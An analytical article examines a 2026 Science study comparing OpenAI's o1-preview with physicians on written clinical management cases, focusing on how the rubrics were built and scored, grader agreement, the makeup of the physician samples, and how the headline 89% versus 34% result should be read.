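# OpenAI's o1 against physicians on management reasoning in the 2026 Science study

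## Management reasoning and what the Science paper tested

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared physicians with OpenAI's large language model o1-preview. They gave the model five written patient cases, each with questions about what to do next. The model scored a median of 89%. Physicians who answered the same cases using conventional resources such as UpToDate (an online clinical reference) and web search, but no language model, scored a median of 34%.

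The scores for the physicians and for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, come from a randomized trial of 2023–24, which Goh, Gallo and colleagues published in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Brodeur and colleagues later ran o1-preview on the trial's cases, and two physicians graded its answers with the trial's rubrics, which list the answers that earn credit and the points for each. The physicians are therefore a historical control, meaning a comparison group from an earlier study.

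The rubrics award points for every answer that an expert panel found reasonable, so a physician who names one sound plan and moves on can miss many points. The 34% is therefore not a failing grade, and Goh and colleagues warn that even 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

### Deciding what to do, as distinct from naming the disease

Management reasoning is how a clinician decides what to do for a particular patient, including which tests to order, how to treat, what to monitor and when to see the patient again. Researchers have studied how doctors diagnose for about a century, but they began studying how doctors choose a plan much more recently. The current concept of management reasoning comes largely from *Management reasoning* (Cook, Sherbino and Durning, 2018), a two-page commentary in the medical journal JAMA.

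A year later, Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) contrasted management with diagnosis in a longer article also titled *Management Reasoning*. Diagnosis is mostly classification. The clinician labels a pattern of symptoms, signs and test results, and the label is usually either right or wrong. The patient's preferences and the local waiting list for a scan can properly change the management plan, but they should not influence the diagnosis. Clinicians also have to negotiate the plan with the patient and adjust it as things develop, whereas a diagnosis can be settled at a single moment, given enough information.

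Goh and colleagues illustrate this with a lung nodule, a small spot on a scan. Suppose a hospital patient has a scan for some other reason and it shows a 2 cm nodule in the upper part of the lung. A nodule of that size in that place has a high chance of being cancer, and this is equally true for every patient who has one. The right next step still differs:

- If the patient is unlikely to come back after discharge, an immediate biopsy may be best.
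- If the health system can reliably organize follow-up, the biopsy can wait for an outpatient appointment.
- A patient who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan (which shows how active the tissue is) as an outpatient.
- For someone with a short life expectancy, repeat imaging to watch the nodule may be enough.

A physician could know everything about lung nodules and still choose badly here by not finding out which of these patients they are treating.

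This makes management awkward to test on paper. In *Management Reasoning* (2018), an essay for the medical site CLOSLER, Cook wrote that diagnosis can be done without the patient, for example by interpreting a vignette (a written patient case), but that management requires communication and shared decisions. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Management reasoning scripts*, reviewed ten videos of simulated clinic visits. In one of the least effective, the physician fluently explained why treatment was needed, recommended a drug, listed its side effects, arranged follow-up and ended the visit without letting the patient speak. That plan might score reasonably well in writing. A vignette can therefore test part of management reasoning, namely whether someone thinks of the relevant options and fits them to the written circumstances, but it can't test the conversation with the patient.

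### GPT-4 and o1-preview

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. The company first trained it on a very large body of text to predict the next word in a document, then used human feedback to make its replies better match what users wanted. GPT-4 ordinarily starts answering a question immediately.

o1-preview is a "reasoning model". OpenAI (2024) released it on 12 September 2024 as the first of a series designed to "spend more time thinking before they respond". In practice the extra time goes into text. Before it writes an answer, the model generates a long chain of thought, something like working notes, in which it can break the problem into steps, try an approach, abandon it and correct mistakes. For the lung nodule, such notes might run through biopsy, scan and watchful waiting and check each against the patient's circumstances before the model commits to a plan. OpenAI's *Learning to reason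 with LLMs* (2024) attributes the ability to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever leads to good results. Accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more computation at the time of answering. Users saw a summary of the notes and never the raw text.

On the management cases, o1-preview's median score was 47 points above GPT-4's, a much larger gain than OpenAI's launch figures for biology would have suggested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, o1-preview beat GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, by about 30 percentage points in physics but only about 4 in biology. These gains aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o is a later model than GPT-4 and answering biology questions is different from managing patients.

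OpenAI has retired o1-preview from its API. Brodeur and colleagues mention o3 as an example of a newer model, but it is also scheduled to shut down, on 11 December 2026.

### Reading the scores

Physicians using conventional resources had a median score of 34%, meaning half of their cases scored higher and half lower. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the scores, was 23 to 48% for those physicians and 79 to 91% for o1-preview, leaving a gap of 31 percentage points between the two ranges.

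Brodeur and colleagues estimate that o1-preview scored 48.4 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.3 to 58.5. A confidence interval gives the uncertainty around an estimate; if researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The estimate is smaller than the 55-point difference between the two medians because it comes from a statistical model of all the scores that accounts for some cases being harder than others and for one person answering several cases. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

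Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what would be expected by chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because graders who give the top mark nearly every time will often agree even if neither reads carefully. Kappa was 0.71 for o1-preview's answers to the management cases, which Brodeur and colleagues call substantial.

### The six experiments

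Only one of the paper's six experiments was entirely about management. It used five vignettes known as the Grey Matters cases. The median score was 89% for o1, 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians who could use GPT-4, and 34% for physicians who could not.

Another experiment used case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, difficult published cases that developers of diagnostic software have used as a test since the 1950s. Across 143 of them, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time, and its first suggestion was correct 52% of the time. On 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted, o1-preview named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The researchers also asked the model which tests it would order next, which is a management decision. Two physicians compared its answers with what the patients'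 own doctors had done and judged the model's suggestions correct in 87.5% of cases. No physicians took this part of the test for comparison.

The landmark cases test management to a lesser extent. They are six vignettes from a 1994 study of computer diagnosis that have never been released publicly, so a model could not have memorized them. According to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Science* paper, most of the points are for diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, but up to six are for three recommended next steps in evaluating the patient. o1-preview's median score was 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for physicians with conventional resources.

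The model scored an estimated 20.2 percentage points higher than the physicians, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.055, against the conventional threshold of 0.05). The confidence interval ran from 0.4 points in the physicians' favor to 40.9 in the model's. Brodeur and colleagues nonetheless write in their abstract that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments". They are more careful in the discussion, where they list the landmark cases among those in which they did not find robust improvement over earlier models. They also dropped "superhuman" from the title between preprint and publication.

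The remaining three experiments had no management component. In one, o1-preview worked through 20 teaching cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients, and physicians graded how well it documented its reasoning. It earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians (fully trained hospital doctors) and 16 of 72 for residents (doctors still in specialty training). On the same cases, it was not significantly better than either group at listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss, and that list arguably matters more to a patient than the quality of the write-up.

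Another experiment tested estimates of how likely a disease is before a test and after a positive or negative result. The models were compared with 553 practitioners, whose estimates varied much more. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4 overall, or slightly better, and was much better on one case about heart disease. According to the preprint's figures, the reference range for the chance of disease after a positive test in that case was 2 to 11%. o1-preview's median estimate was 10.9% and the practitioners' was 70%. On a urinary infection case, o1-preview's median was closer to the reference range than the practitioners' before the test and after a negative result, but further from it after a positive result. The reference range after a positive result was 0 to 8.3%, while the practitioners' median was 80% and o1-preview's was 90%.

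The emergency room experiment drew the most on real clinical work, and news reports often conflated it with the management result. It used the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the full o1 model instead of the preview. At three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two attending physicians read the same text from the record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians then graded the lists without knowing whether o1 or a physician had written them. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs to be seen and the record contains the least information, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission to the ward or intensive care, o1 scored 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%, and the differences were no longer significant.

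Those scores cover only diagnoses, not decisions about whether to admit a patient, which drug to start or what to do in the next ten minutes. Brodeur and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that emergency decisions often depend less on diagnostic accuracy than on triage, immediate management and where the patient should go.

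## The five cases and how answers were scored, 2023

Goh and colleagues adapted the five management cases in their trial from episodes of "Gray Matters", a series about management reasoning on Core IM's *Internal Medicine Podcast*, a show for doctors. They spelled the series name "Grey Matters". Panels of generalists and subspecialists, including five of the trial's authors, had constructed each case to explore how physicians decide when there is no clear right answer. The cases are based on real patients, and the researchers chose them to cover a broad range of general medicine. Five was the practical limit, because nobody in the pilot sessions finished more than five in an hour.

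Goh and colleagues don't name the episodes they used, but two are easy to guess. Core IM's *#117 Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) covers when to start blood thinners for an irregular heart rhythm that appears after surgery, and which devices can monitor the heart after the patient goes home. Both topics come up in the one case the researchers published in full. Core IM's *#111 Discharges with Incidental Findings* (2022) covers which lung nodules need investigation in hospital and what to do about patients who may not come back. The trial paper's nodule example closely resembles this discussion.

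The researchers rewrote the cases for the trial, so neither GPT-4 nor the participants could have seen the vignettes beforehand. However, the podcast's discussion of the same dilemmas was public, so a participant could have listened to it and a language model could have trained on the show notes or transcripts. Both episodes came out before October 2023, which Brodeur and colleagues give as the end of o1-preview's pretraining data. Exposure to the podcast would be much weaker than seeing the questions and point values, but it would mean the problems weren't entirely new.

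Brodeur and colleagues have since deposited the rubrics in Zenodo, a public repository, while they share the cases only on request.

Physicians received each case in stages. They had to answer the questions about one stage before the survey software showed them the next, and they could not change earlier answers. Hospital doctors similarly have to make decisions before they know what will happen later. GPT-4 had an advantage in this respect, because the researchers' prompt for the published case contained both stages and all the questions at once.

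### Writing the rubrics

Management questions usually have several acceptable answers, so Goh and colleagues had a separate group of five decide which answers deserved credit in each case. Each group had one member of the study team, two generalists and two subspecialists in the relevant field. Together, the five groups make up the "25 physician experts" that Brodeur and colleagues mention.

Each group settled its rubric through what Goh and colleagues call an iterative modified Delphi process. In the standard Delphi method, experts give their judgments separately, usually by questionnaire. A coordinator shows everyone how the group responded, and the experts reconsider and answer again until their opinions converge or stop changing. Because people answer separately, the most senior or most talkative expert has less influence than in an ordinary meeting. Modified versions vary, but often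 the experts start from a draft or meet to discuss the remaining disagreements.

In writing a rubric, the experts judge which answers to list and how many points each should carry. If one expert wants to credit a thyroid test and another thinks it's unnecessary, the process should end with the test either left out or listed at a value most of the group can accept. Goh and colleagues don't report how many rounds their groups needed or how much agreement they required, so it's hard to know how contested any particular rubric item was.

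The researchers then tried each rubric on two pilot groups and revised it in response to feedback. They also collected two preliminary sets of answers, from ten people in total, to practice grading. Three graders scored these separately, then met in person to agree on how to apply the rubrics.

Two members of the team, Ethan Goh and Hannah Kerman, independently labeled every question by whether it called for reasoning about the particular patient or more general reasoning, and by whether it concerned management, diagnosis or recall of facts. With a lung nodule, asking what the nodule might be is a diagnostic question, asking which circumstances should determine the next step is a management question, and asking for the risk factors for cancer is recall. Goh and Kerman agreed on every label.

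The total score combines management, diagnostic and recall questions, so the 34% and 89% medians don't measure management alone. Every completed case had management questions, but only about 40% had recall questions and a similar share had diagnostic ones, which would fit two of the five cases for each type.

### How points add up

Many questions on the rubrics cap the credit available, so a physician might earn points for two items from a list of four and gain nothing by naming the rest. Goh and colleagues say they set these caps to reward appropriate answers over exhaustive ones. A wrong answer scores zero, with no points deducted. Goh and colleagues note that other tests of clinical reasoning are scored the same way, including Step 2 Clinical Skills, formerly part of the US licensing exam.

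The researchers then converted each case's total to a 0–100 scale, which gives every case the same range however many points its rubric has. In a case with 23 points, each one is worth about 4.3 percentage points, so a single point can noticeably change the score.

The warning that 40% is neither a pass nor a fail follows from these rules. Examiners ordinarily set a passing mark by asking what a competent candidate should know. According to Goh and colleagues, a higher score on these rubrics means a more comprehensive answer, but there is no clear cutoff for high-quality care.

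The 0–100 score can't reflect whether a suggestion is dangerous, so one of the graders, Adam Rodman, separately rated every response for potential harm without knowing which group it came from. He rated the likelihood of harm as low, medium or high, and its extent as none, mild to moderate, or severe (including death). Goh and colleagues treat these ratings as exploratory and don't include them in the score.

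### Atrial fibrillation after surgery

The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* contains one case with its rubric and two physicians' answers. One answer scored 21 of 23 points, or 91%, and the other scored 8, or 35%. These scores happen to be very close to the headline medians of 89% and 34%, so the two answers give a fair idea of what responses with such scores can look like.

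The patient is a 72-year-old woman with acid reflux, type 2 diabetes and poorly controlled high blood pressure. She arrives with fever, chills and abdominal pain. A scan shows that her inflamed gallbladder has perforated and the infection has spread to the lining of her abdomen. Surgeons remove the gallbladder through an open incision, and the operation goes well.

The next day, her heart monitor picks up three short runs of atrial fibrillation, each lasting 15 to 20 seconds. In atrial fibrillation the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly, which allows clots to form that can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. She has no symptoms, her blood pressure and heart rate are normal, and she is otherwise recovering well. The physician has to say whether she needs further monitoring, tests or treatment.

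The second stage appears only after this. Nothing happens on days two and three, but on day four, the day before she is due to go home, she has another episode. It lasts two hours, again without symptoms, and stops by itself. The physician now has to decide whether to recommend therapeutic anticoagulation (a full treatment dose of a blood thinner), which drug to use, and whether to send her home with a heart monitor.

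It's unclear whether she should get a blood thinner. Blood thinners lower the risk of stroke but raise the risk of bleeding, and she has just had major surgery. It's also unclear whether the irregular rhythm is a passing effect of the illness or a lasting condition. In its introduction to the podcast episode, the American College of Physicians (ACP) says there have been no clear guidelines or consensus on new atrial fibrillation, and that doctors differ on whether and when to start a blood thinner. It adds that newer research and guidelines have clarified the long-term risk, but hospital doctors have not widely changed their practice.

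The table shows the rubric. The supplement gives only each physician's total, so the points in the last two columns are reconstructed from the wording of the answers.

| Question | What earns points | Maximum | 91% answer | 35% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: any further monitoring, tests or treatment? | Low-dose blood thinner to prevent clots in the veins (1); thyroid test (1); up to two of: heart ultrasound, checking or correcting electrolytes, looking for other triggers such as pain (1 each) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
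| Day 4: start a full-dose blood thinner? What factors matter? | Yes (2); patient's preference or tolerance of risk (2); a stroke risk score (2, or 1 for only one or two of its components); up to three of: a bleeding risk score, length of episodes, number of episodes since surgery, ultrasound findings, share of time in atrial fibrillation (1 each) | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Which blood thinner? | Any of five suitable drugs, such as apixaban (3); heparin through a drip (1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
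| A heart monitor at home? Which type, what affects the choice, and how would you use the results? | Yes (1); a Holter or patch monitor (1); up to two of: cost, insurance approval, length of monitoring, risk of a lethal rhythm (1 each); deciding about the blood thinner (1); up to two of: need for rate control, rhythm control or more tests (1 each) | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Total awarded | | 23 | 21 | 8 |

The reconstructed score for the 91% answer is 20 points, one fewer than the graders gave. They may have credited a remark about how permanent the rhythm problem was, or the physician's plan for a blood thinner on day one. The 35% answer mentions the duration of the episodes as a reason against treatment, which could have earned a ninth point, but the graders gave it 8. Scoring therefore involved some judgment, even with a rubric this detailed.

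The physician who scored 91% began by checking electrolytes and thyroid function, and considered a heart ultrasound. The physician also calculated the patient's CHA2DS2-VASc score, the standard estimate of stroke risk in atrial fibrillation. The patient scores 4, with one point each for high blood pressure, diabetes, being aged 65 to 74 and being female. The physician recommended a blood thinner and listed many things that could change the decision, including whether the patient was willing to take it, could afford it, or had a history of falls or bleeding. The stroke score appears only in the reply about day one, although the two grading points for it belong to the question about day four. The graders almost certainly credited it anyway, because the physician's total was 21 points.

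The physician who scored 35% wrote much less. For day one, this physician suggested a heart ultrasound, blood tests for heart damage and perhaps a monitor after discharge. On day four, the physician advised against a blood thinner for now, citing the recent surgery and the duration of the episodes, and proposed a monitor with early cardiology follow-up. Asked what factors would influence the decision, the physician named medical history, activity level, discharge lab results and close follow-up, none of which earned a point.

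The two plans have much in common despite the 13-point gap in their scores. Both physicians would use apixaban if the patient needed a blood thinner, though the second also accepts rivaroxaban. Both would send her home with a patch monitor and use the results to reconsider whether she needs treatment. Most of the gap comes from the day-four question, on which the first physician earned at least seven points and the second apparently none.

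About 11 of the 23 points are for actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or choosing a monitor. The other 12 are for the considerations behind those choices and the uses of the monitor's results. By the reconstruction above, the 35% answer earned 6 of the 11 points for actions and 2 of the 12 for considerations.

The decision about the blood thinner is worth only two points, and only "yes" earns them, even though doctors disagree on the question. A physician who said "no" and covered everything else could still score 21, the same as the high-scoring answer. The low-scoring physician could have reached 14 points, or 61%, by saying "yes" and adding that the decision depended on the stroke score and the patient's wishes. That physician may have considered both without writing them down, but the score would be the same if they hadn't. Failing to consider them would be a real gap in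 the reasoning, since a patient's wishes matter a great deal here.

The better answer also shows the effect of scoring without deductions. Asked the day-one question, the physician proposed to "likely start her on apixaban" if she had no bleeding risk factors. That would mean giving a full treatment drug one day after open abdominal surgery, for episodes lasting seconds. The rubric gives points only for a low preventive dose at that stage. Some doctors would consider the physician's suggestion risky, but it could not lower the score.

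The supplement presents the 8-point response (35%) as an example of a low score, but 35% is about the median for physicians with conventional resources across the five cases. Physicians may have done better than that on this case. The supplement doesn't state whether the physician who scored 91% had access to GPT-4, so that answer isn't evidence of how well a doctor could do without it.

### The weight-loss question

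Another rubric requires a much longer list. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd, a critic of the *Science* paper, describes an example from that paper's supplement. Its first question is how to investigate a patient's unintended weight loss, and it is worth 19 points, spread over 22 lines. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient has enough to eat.

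Giving those two items the same value is partly reasonable, because cancer and hunger can both cause weight loss, and a doctor who orders the scan without asking about food could miss a simple explanation. But the items differ greatly in cost, risk and what they might find, and the points don't reflect those differences or the order of the steps. A doctor would normally start with some questions and basic tests, then use the results to decide what to do next. Under the rubric as allenlimd describes it, answers earn credit for naming items, with no penalty for excessive or wrong tests.

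Full credit also takes many more items here than in the atrial fibrillation case, where a physician could get full credit on a list by naming two items out of three, three out of five or two out of four. If each line of the weight-loss question is worth one point, full credit takes 19 items out of 22. Six or seven items would score about 34%, and 17 would score 89%. A physician who named the seven most useful first steps could be managing the patient very sensibly and still score poorly.

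allenlimd notes that a later question in the same rubric, about antibiotics, differs by explicitly listing some clinically wrong choices as worth zero. That makes it closer to a conventional test with right and wrong answers, though a wrong choice still doesn't cancel points earned elsewhere.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues, who ran the trial, acknowledged in their 2024 preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored better only because they wrote longer answers.

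### Grading in the 2023–24 trial

Adam Rodman, Eric Strong and Kathleen Lane, three of the trial's authors, graded the responses. Rodman and Strong had also served on the panels that constructed the cases. This should have helped them apply the rubrics as intended, but it leaves open how well an outsider would apply them from the written text alone.

Two of the three graders independently scored each response without knowing which group it came from. The researchers had mixed GPT-4's own answers with the physicians' before grading began. When the two graders differed by more than 10% of the final score, they met to try to reach a consensus. If that means 10% of the available points, the threshold in the atrial fibrillation case was 2.3 points, so a two-point difference (almost nine percentage points) would not have required a discussion.

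The graders agreed on 328 of the 400 completed cases, or 82%. Goh and colleagues report a pooled kappa of 0.80, using a weighted version of the measure that counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. The figure varied considerably by case:

| Case | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.82 |
| 4 (atrial fibrillation) | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.89 |

The published example is thus the case on which graders agreed most, and the rubrics for the other four may be less clear. Case 1 evidently left more room for interpretation.

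Such disagreements are far too small to produce the 48-percentage-point gap between physicians and o1-preview. It would be harder to detect if one set of graders were consistently more lenient than the other, because kappa only compares graders who scored the same answers, and two other physicians later graded o1-preview's answers.

High agreement also can't show that the rubrics measure good care. Two people can agree on whether an answer mentions a thyroid test without knowing whether the test would help the patient. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had gathered evidence of the rubrics' validity outside their trial, and the trial did not examine whether physicians with higher scores manage real patients better.

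## The 92 physicians who answered the cases, 2023 to 2024

The 34% median comes from 46 physicians, half of the 92 who took part in the 2023–24 trial. The researchers enrolled participants between 30 November 2023 and 21 April 2024, recruiting through the email lists of three academic centers: Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia. In the trial's preprint, Goh and colleagues describe the participants as coming "from across the United States", so the lists evidently reached some doctors who worked outside those centers.

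According to the trial's registry entry, Stanford University's *Physician Reasoning on Management Cases With Large Language Models*, participants had to be licensed physicians who were seeing patients at the time. They also needed at least two completed years of training after medical school and a background in internal, family or emergency medicine. Residencies in internal and family medicine usually last three years, so residents in those fields were close to finishing.

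Of the 92 physicians, 67 (73%) were attendings and 25 (27%) were residents. Internal medicine accounted for 74% of the group, emergency medicine for 20% and family medicine for 6.5%. The median time in practice was 5.8 years, and the middle half had between 3 and 9 years. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes these years as time in practice in its text but as years in medical training in its table, so it isn't quite clear what they include. If the count starts at graduation from medical school, the median participant had finished a three-year residency less than three years earlier.

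The researchers randomly assigned 46 physicians to conventional resources and 46 to the same resources plus GPT-4. The conventional-resources group had 33 attendings and 13 residents. By specialty, it had 32 internists, 10 emergency physicians and 4 family physicians. The GPT-4 group was similar but had 36 internists.

The trial was designed to compare these two groups, and randomization makes that comparison fair. The researchers aimed for at least 84 participants because a calculation from pilot data suggested that this would be enough to detect a difference between the groups. Randomization doesn't make either group representative of American doctors, though. Measuring how well doctors in general manage patients would require a different sample, probably with many more community hospitals and fewer volunteers from academic email lists.

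### One hour for up to five cases

Physicians took the test in small groups, remotely or in a computer lab, with a study coordinator supervising. The researchers gave them one hour to finish as many of the five cases as they could, but asked them to put the quality of their answers ahead of finishing all five. Physicians could use any references they normally used at work, including the drug reference Epocrates. Residents received $100 and attendings $200.

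The 46 physicians in that group completed 197 of a possible 230 cases, or about 4.3 of the five cases each, so about 14% are missing. They spent a mean of 690 seconds (11.5 minutes) on a case, which means completed cases took up about 49 minutes of the average physician's hour. The other 11 minutes presumably went to unfinished cases or were unused.

The schedule was fairly tight. Five cases at the mean pace would take 57.5 minutes, and half of the completed cases took less than 9.5 minutes each. In that time a physician had to read the case in stages, look up anything uncertain, decide what to do and type the answers, and could not go back to add anything.

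The researchers analyzed only cases in which the physician had reached the final question, so cases left unfinished when time ran out don't lower the average. If a physician hurried through the last few questions to finish a case, the analysis still included those answers.

Across both groups, physicians who spent longer on a case scored slightly higher, by 0.6 points on the 0–100 scale for each additional minute (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.8). At that rate, doubling the median time from 9.5 to 19 minutes would add about 6 points, raising a score of 34% to 40%. This is a correlation, and slower physicians may score higher because they are more thorough. It also can't be used to predict scores if physicians had hours to work. Still, it gives little reason to think that a somewhat longer session would have brought them close to 89%.

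Better evidence on time pressure comes from a companion trial of diagnosis, which supplied the physician scores for the landmark cases in the *Science* paper. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians between 29 November and 29 December 2023. As in the management trial, participants were recruited from the same three email lists, offered essentially the same pay and given an hour. The 25 physicians with conventional resources had a median score of 74% and spent a median of 565 seconds on each case, compared with 571 seconds in the management trial.

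The physicians in the diagnosis trial had, if anything, less experience. Almost half were residents, and the median time in practice was three years. Similar doctors working at the same pace can therefore score far above 34% on a written test, which suggests that most of the difference comes from the task and how the researchers scored it.

One likely reason is that the diagnostic questions specified how much to write. Physicians had to give three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. A physician who filled in every box correctly would get nearly all the points. The management questions were more open. A physician asked whether a patient needs "any further monitoring, tests or treatment" has to guess how many items to list, and a busy doctor will often stop at what seems necessary.

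Seniority made almost no difference in the diagnosis trial, where attendings using conventional resources scored a median of 75% and residents 74%. The management article doesn't report scores by seniority, but the diagnosis result makes it less likely that the 13 residents in the conventional-resources group lowered that group's score.

### Scores with conventional resources

The mean score was 35.7% (standard deviation 15.5 points), and the median was 34.4%. The table breaks the scores down by the researchers' question labels. Each question has two labels, so the groups overlap.

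| Questions | Completed cases | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Middle half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 197 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 22.5–47.8 |
| Management | 197 | 33.4 | 30.0 | 19.3–45.5 |
| Diagnosis | 77 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 33.3–66.7 |
| Recall of facts | 78 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 15.6–100 |
| Specific to the patient | 197 | 34.9 | 35.2 | 20.8–48.5 |
| General | 80 | 26.5 | 24.6 | 17.5–33.3 |

The physicians' median on the management questions alone was 30%, a little below their overall median because the easier diagnostic and recall questions raised the total. Brodeur and colleagues report only o1-preview's total score, 89%, in their article, not its score on the management questions alone.

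Recall scores varied widely. At least a quarter of the cases with recall questions received full marks on them, while another quarter received less than 16%. This spread is expected when a question is worth only a few points and a physician either remembers or quickly finds the answer, or doesn't.

Physicians did worse on general questions than on questions about the particular patient, which is more surprising. If their main weakness had been failing to fit the plan to the patient, they should have done worse on the patient-specific questions. General questions may call for longer lists, where physicians who write short answers lose more points. But the general, diagnostic and recall questions each appeared in only about 40% of completed cases, so some of the differences in the table may come from which cases contained them.

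Adam Rodman separately graded the same answers for potential harm. He judged 11.4% of the conventional-resources group's responses to have a medium likelihood of causing harm and 2.9% a high likelihood, leaving about 86% with a low likelihood. He rated the extent of possible harm as mild to moderate in 5.3% of responses and severe in 7.5%.

A group can thus miss about two-thirds of the available points while most of its answers look fairly safe to an experienced physician. This fits with physicians losing many points by leaving things out and only some by proposing something dangerous. But the ratings are one person's judgment, and possible severe harm in one response out of 13 is still concerning.

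A sample of 46 physicians is large enough to estimate the average score on these five cases. Even on the cautious assumption that all of one physician's answers add no more information than a single case, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. The choice of cases and physicians creates much more doubt than the number of physicians.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* also gives two slightly different sets of case counts. Its text has 176 completed cases for physicians with GPT-4 and 199 for physicians with conventional resources, while its tables and figures have 178 and 197. Both sets add up to 375, so two cases seem to have moved from one group to the other. The trial's preprint has the same mismatch. Brodeur and colleagues used 176 and 199 in an early version of their own paper and changed to 178 and 197 for publication in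 *Science*.

The discrepancy has almost no effect on the comparison. Even if both disputed cases had scored 0 or 100, adding them to the conventional-resources group would change its mean by less than one point. The raw scores are on Figshare, a public data repository.

### What a generalist with an hour can stand for

These physicians reasonably represent general hospital and emergency doctors who have to write a first plan quickly, with references at hand but no one to ask, as can happen on a night shift. A fair estimate is that such a doctor's plan would include 34% of an expert panel's list.

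The 92 physicians are a poor stand-in for specialists. The trial measured one generalist's answer against the combined suggestions of a five-person panel, some of whom knew the subject much better. In practice, a generalist treating the woman with atrial fibrillation after gallbladder surgery could call a cardiologist about the blood thinner and ask the surgeon about the risk of bleeding. The researchers describe the available resources as references and websites, and a physician who would sensibly have asked for help had to answer without it.

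Some participants were also working outside their usual job. Ten of the 46 were emergency physicians, who would rarely decide which heart monitor a surgical patient should take home on her fifth day in hospital. They could look up the options, but they would have less routine to rely on than an internist. The published results don't separate scores by specialty, so it's unclear how much this mattered.

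The physicians also had to make decisions within the hour that would normally be days apart. In the atrial fibrillation case, three days pass between the first irregular rhythms and the decision about treatment. During that time, a hospital doctor would see the patient each morning, get test results back, talk to her and perhaps change the plan, but physicians in the trial made their decisions for these two points a few minutes apart.

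The test measured what physicians wrote, and they had little incentive to write everything they knew. They received a flat fee, with no bonus for a higher score and no patient who would suffer from an omission. A doctor might check a patient's electrolytes every morning without thinking to mention it in a survey. The 34% is therefore probably an underestimate of what the same doctors would do on a ward. But they also answered without interruptions or other patients waiting, and they knew they would be graded, which would tend to raise the score. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

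### "Hundreds of physicians"

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that five of their experiments had "a baseline of hundreds of physicians", and in their discussion, "hundreds of expert physicians". This is correct for the paper as a whole, but each experiment had its own comparison group, and most were small.

By far the largest group comes from *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), a paper survey of people working in primary care. The survey ran from June 2018 to November 2019, years before the management trial, and took a median of 20 minutes. Of the 553 people who answered every question needed for the analysis, 492 were physicians and 61 were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. None of these physicians answered the Grey Matters cases as part of the survey.

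Morgan and colleagues also asked about some treatment decisions. For example, 72.5% of respondents said they would still give antibiotics for suspected pneumonia after a negative chest X-ray. But the *Science* paper used only the probability estimates, so its comparison of management reasoning did not include these answers.

The figures for two smaller groups of physicians come from earlier studies. For the NEJM Healer cases, a hospital press release, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), lists 21 attendings and 18 residents. Each worked through one case in four stages, so 18 residents could produce 72 write-ups. For the NEJM case conferences, the physician scores come from *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), in which 20 internists worked through 302 cases.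 Brodeur and colleagues used 101 of those cases, so their physician scores come from at most 20 people.

| Experiment | Attendings | Residents | All physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of probability | 202 | 290 | 492 |
| Grey Matters management cases | 67 | 25 | 92 |
| Landmark cases | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| NEJM Healer cases | 21 | 18 | 39 |
| NEJM case conferences | up to 20 | 0 | up to 20 |
| Emergency room cases | 2 | 0 | 2 |
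| Total | up to 338 | 357 | up to 695 |

The true total may be a little lower than 695. The management and diagnosis trials recruited from the same email lists and overlapped for a month, so some physicians could have taken part in both.

About 71% of the physicians in the table come from the probability survey, which leaves at most 203 others. Just over half of all the physicians were residents, so "expert" somewhat overstates the experience of the group as a whole. The term fits the management trial better, since nearly three-quarters of its participants were attendings.

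Ninety-two physicians answered the management cases, and 46 of them had GPT-4 to help. The 34% figure comes from the other 46, who make up about 7% of the physicians in the paper. News reports gave the total number of physicians without breaking it down by experiment. TechTarget, a technology news site, reported that the researchers had compared the model with hundreds of physicians across various experiments, and included management planning among the tasks. A reader could easily conclude from this that hundreds of doctors had answered the management cases.

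## GPT-4 as assistant and alone on the same cases, 2023 to 2024

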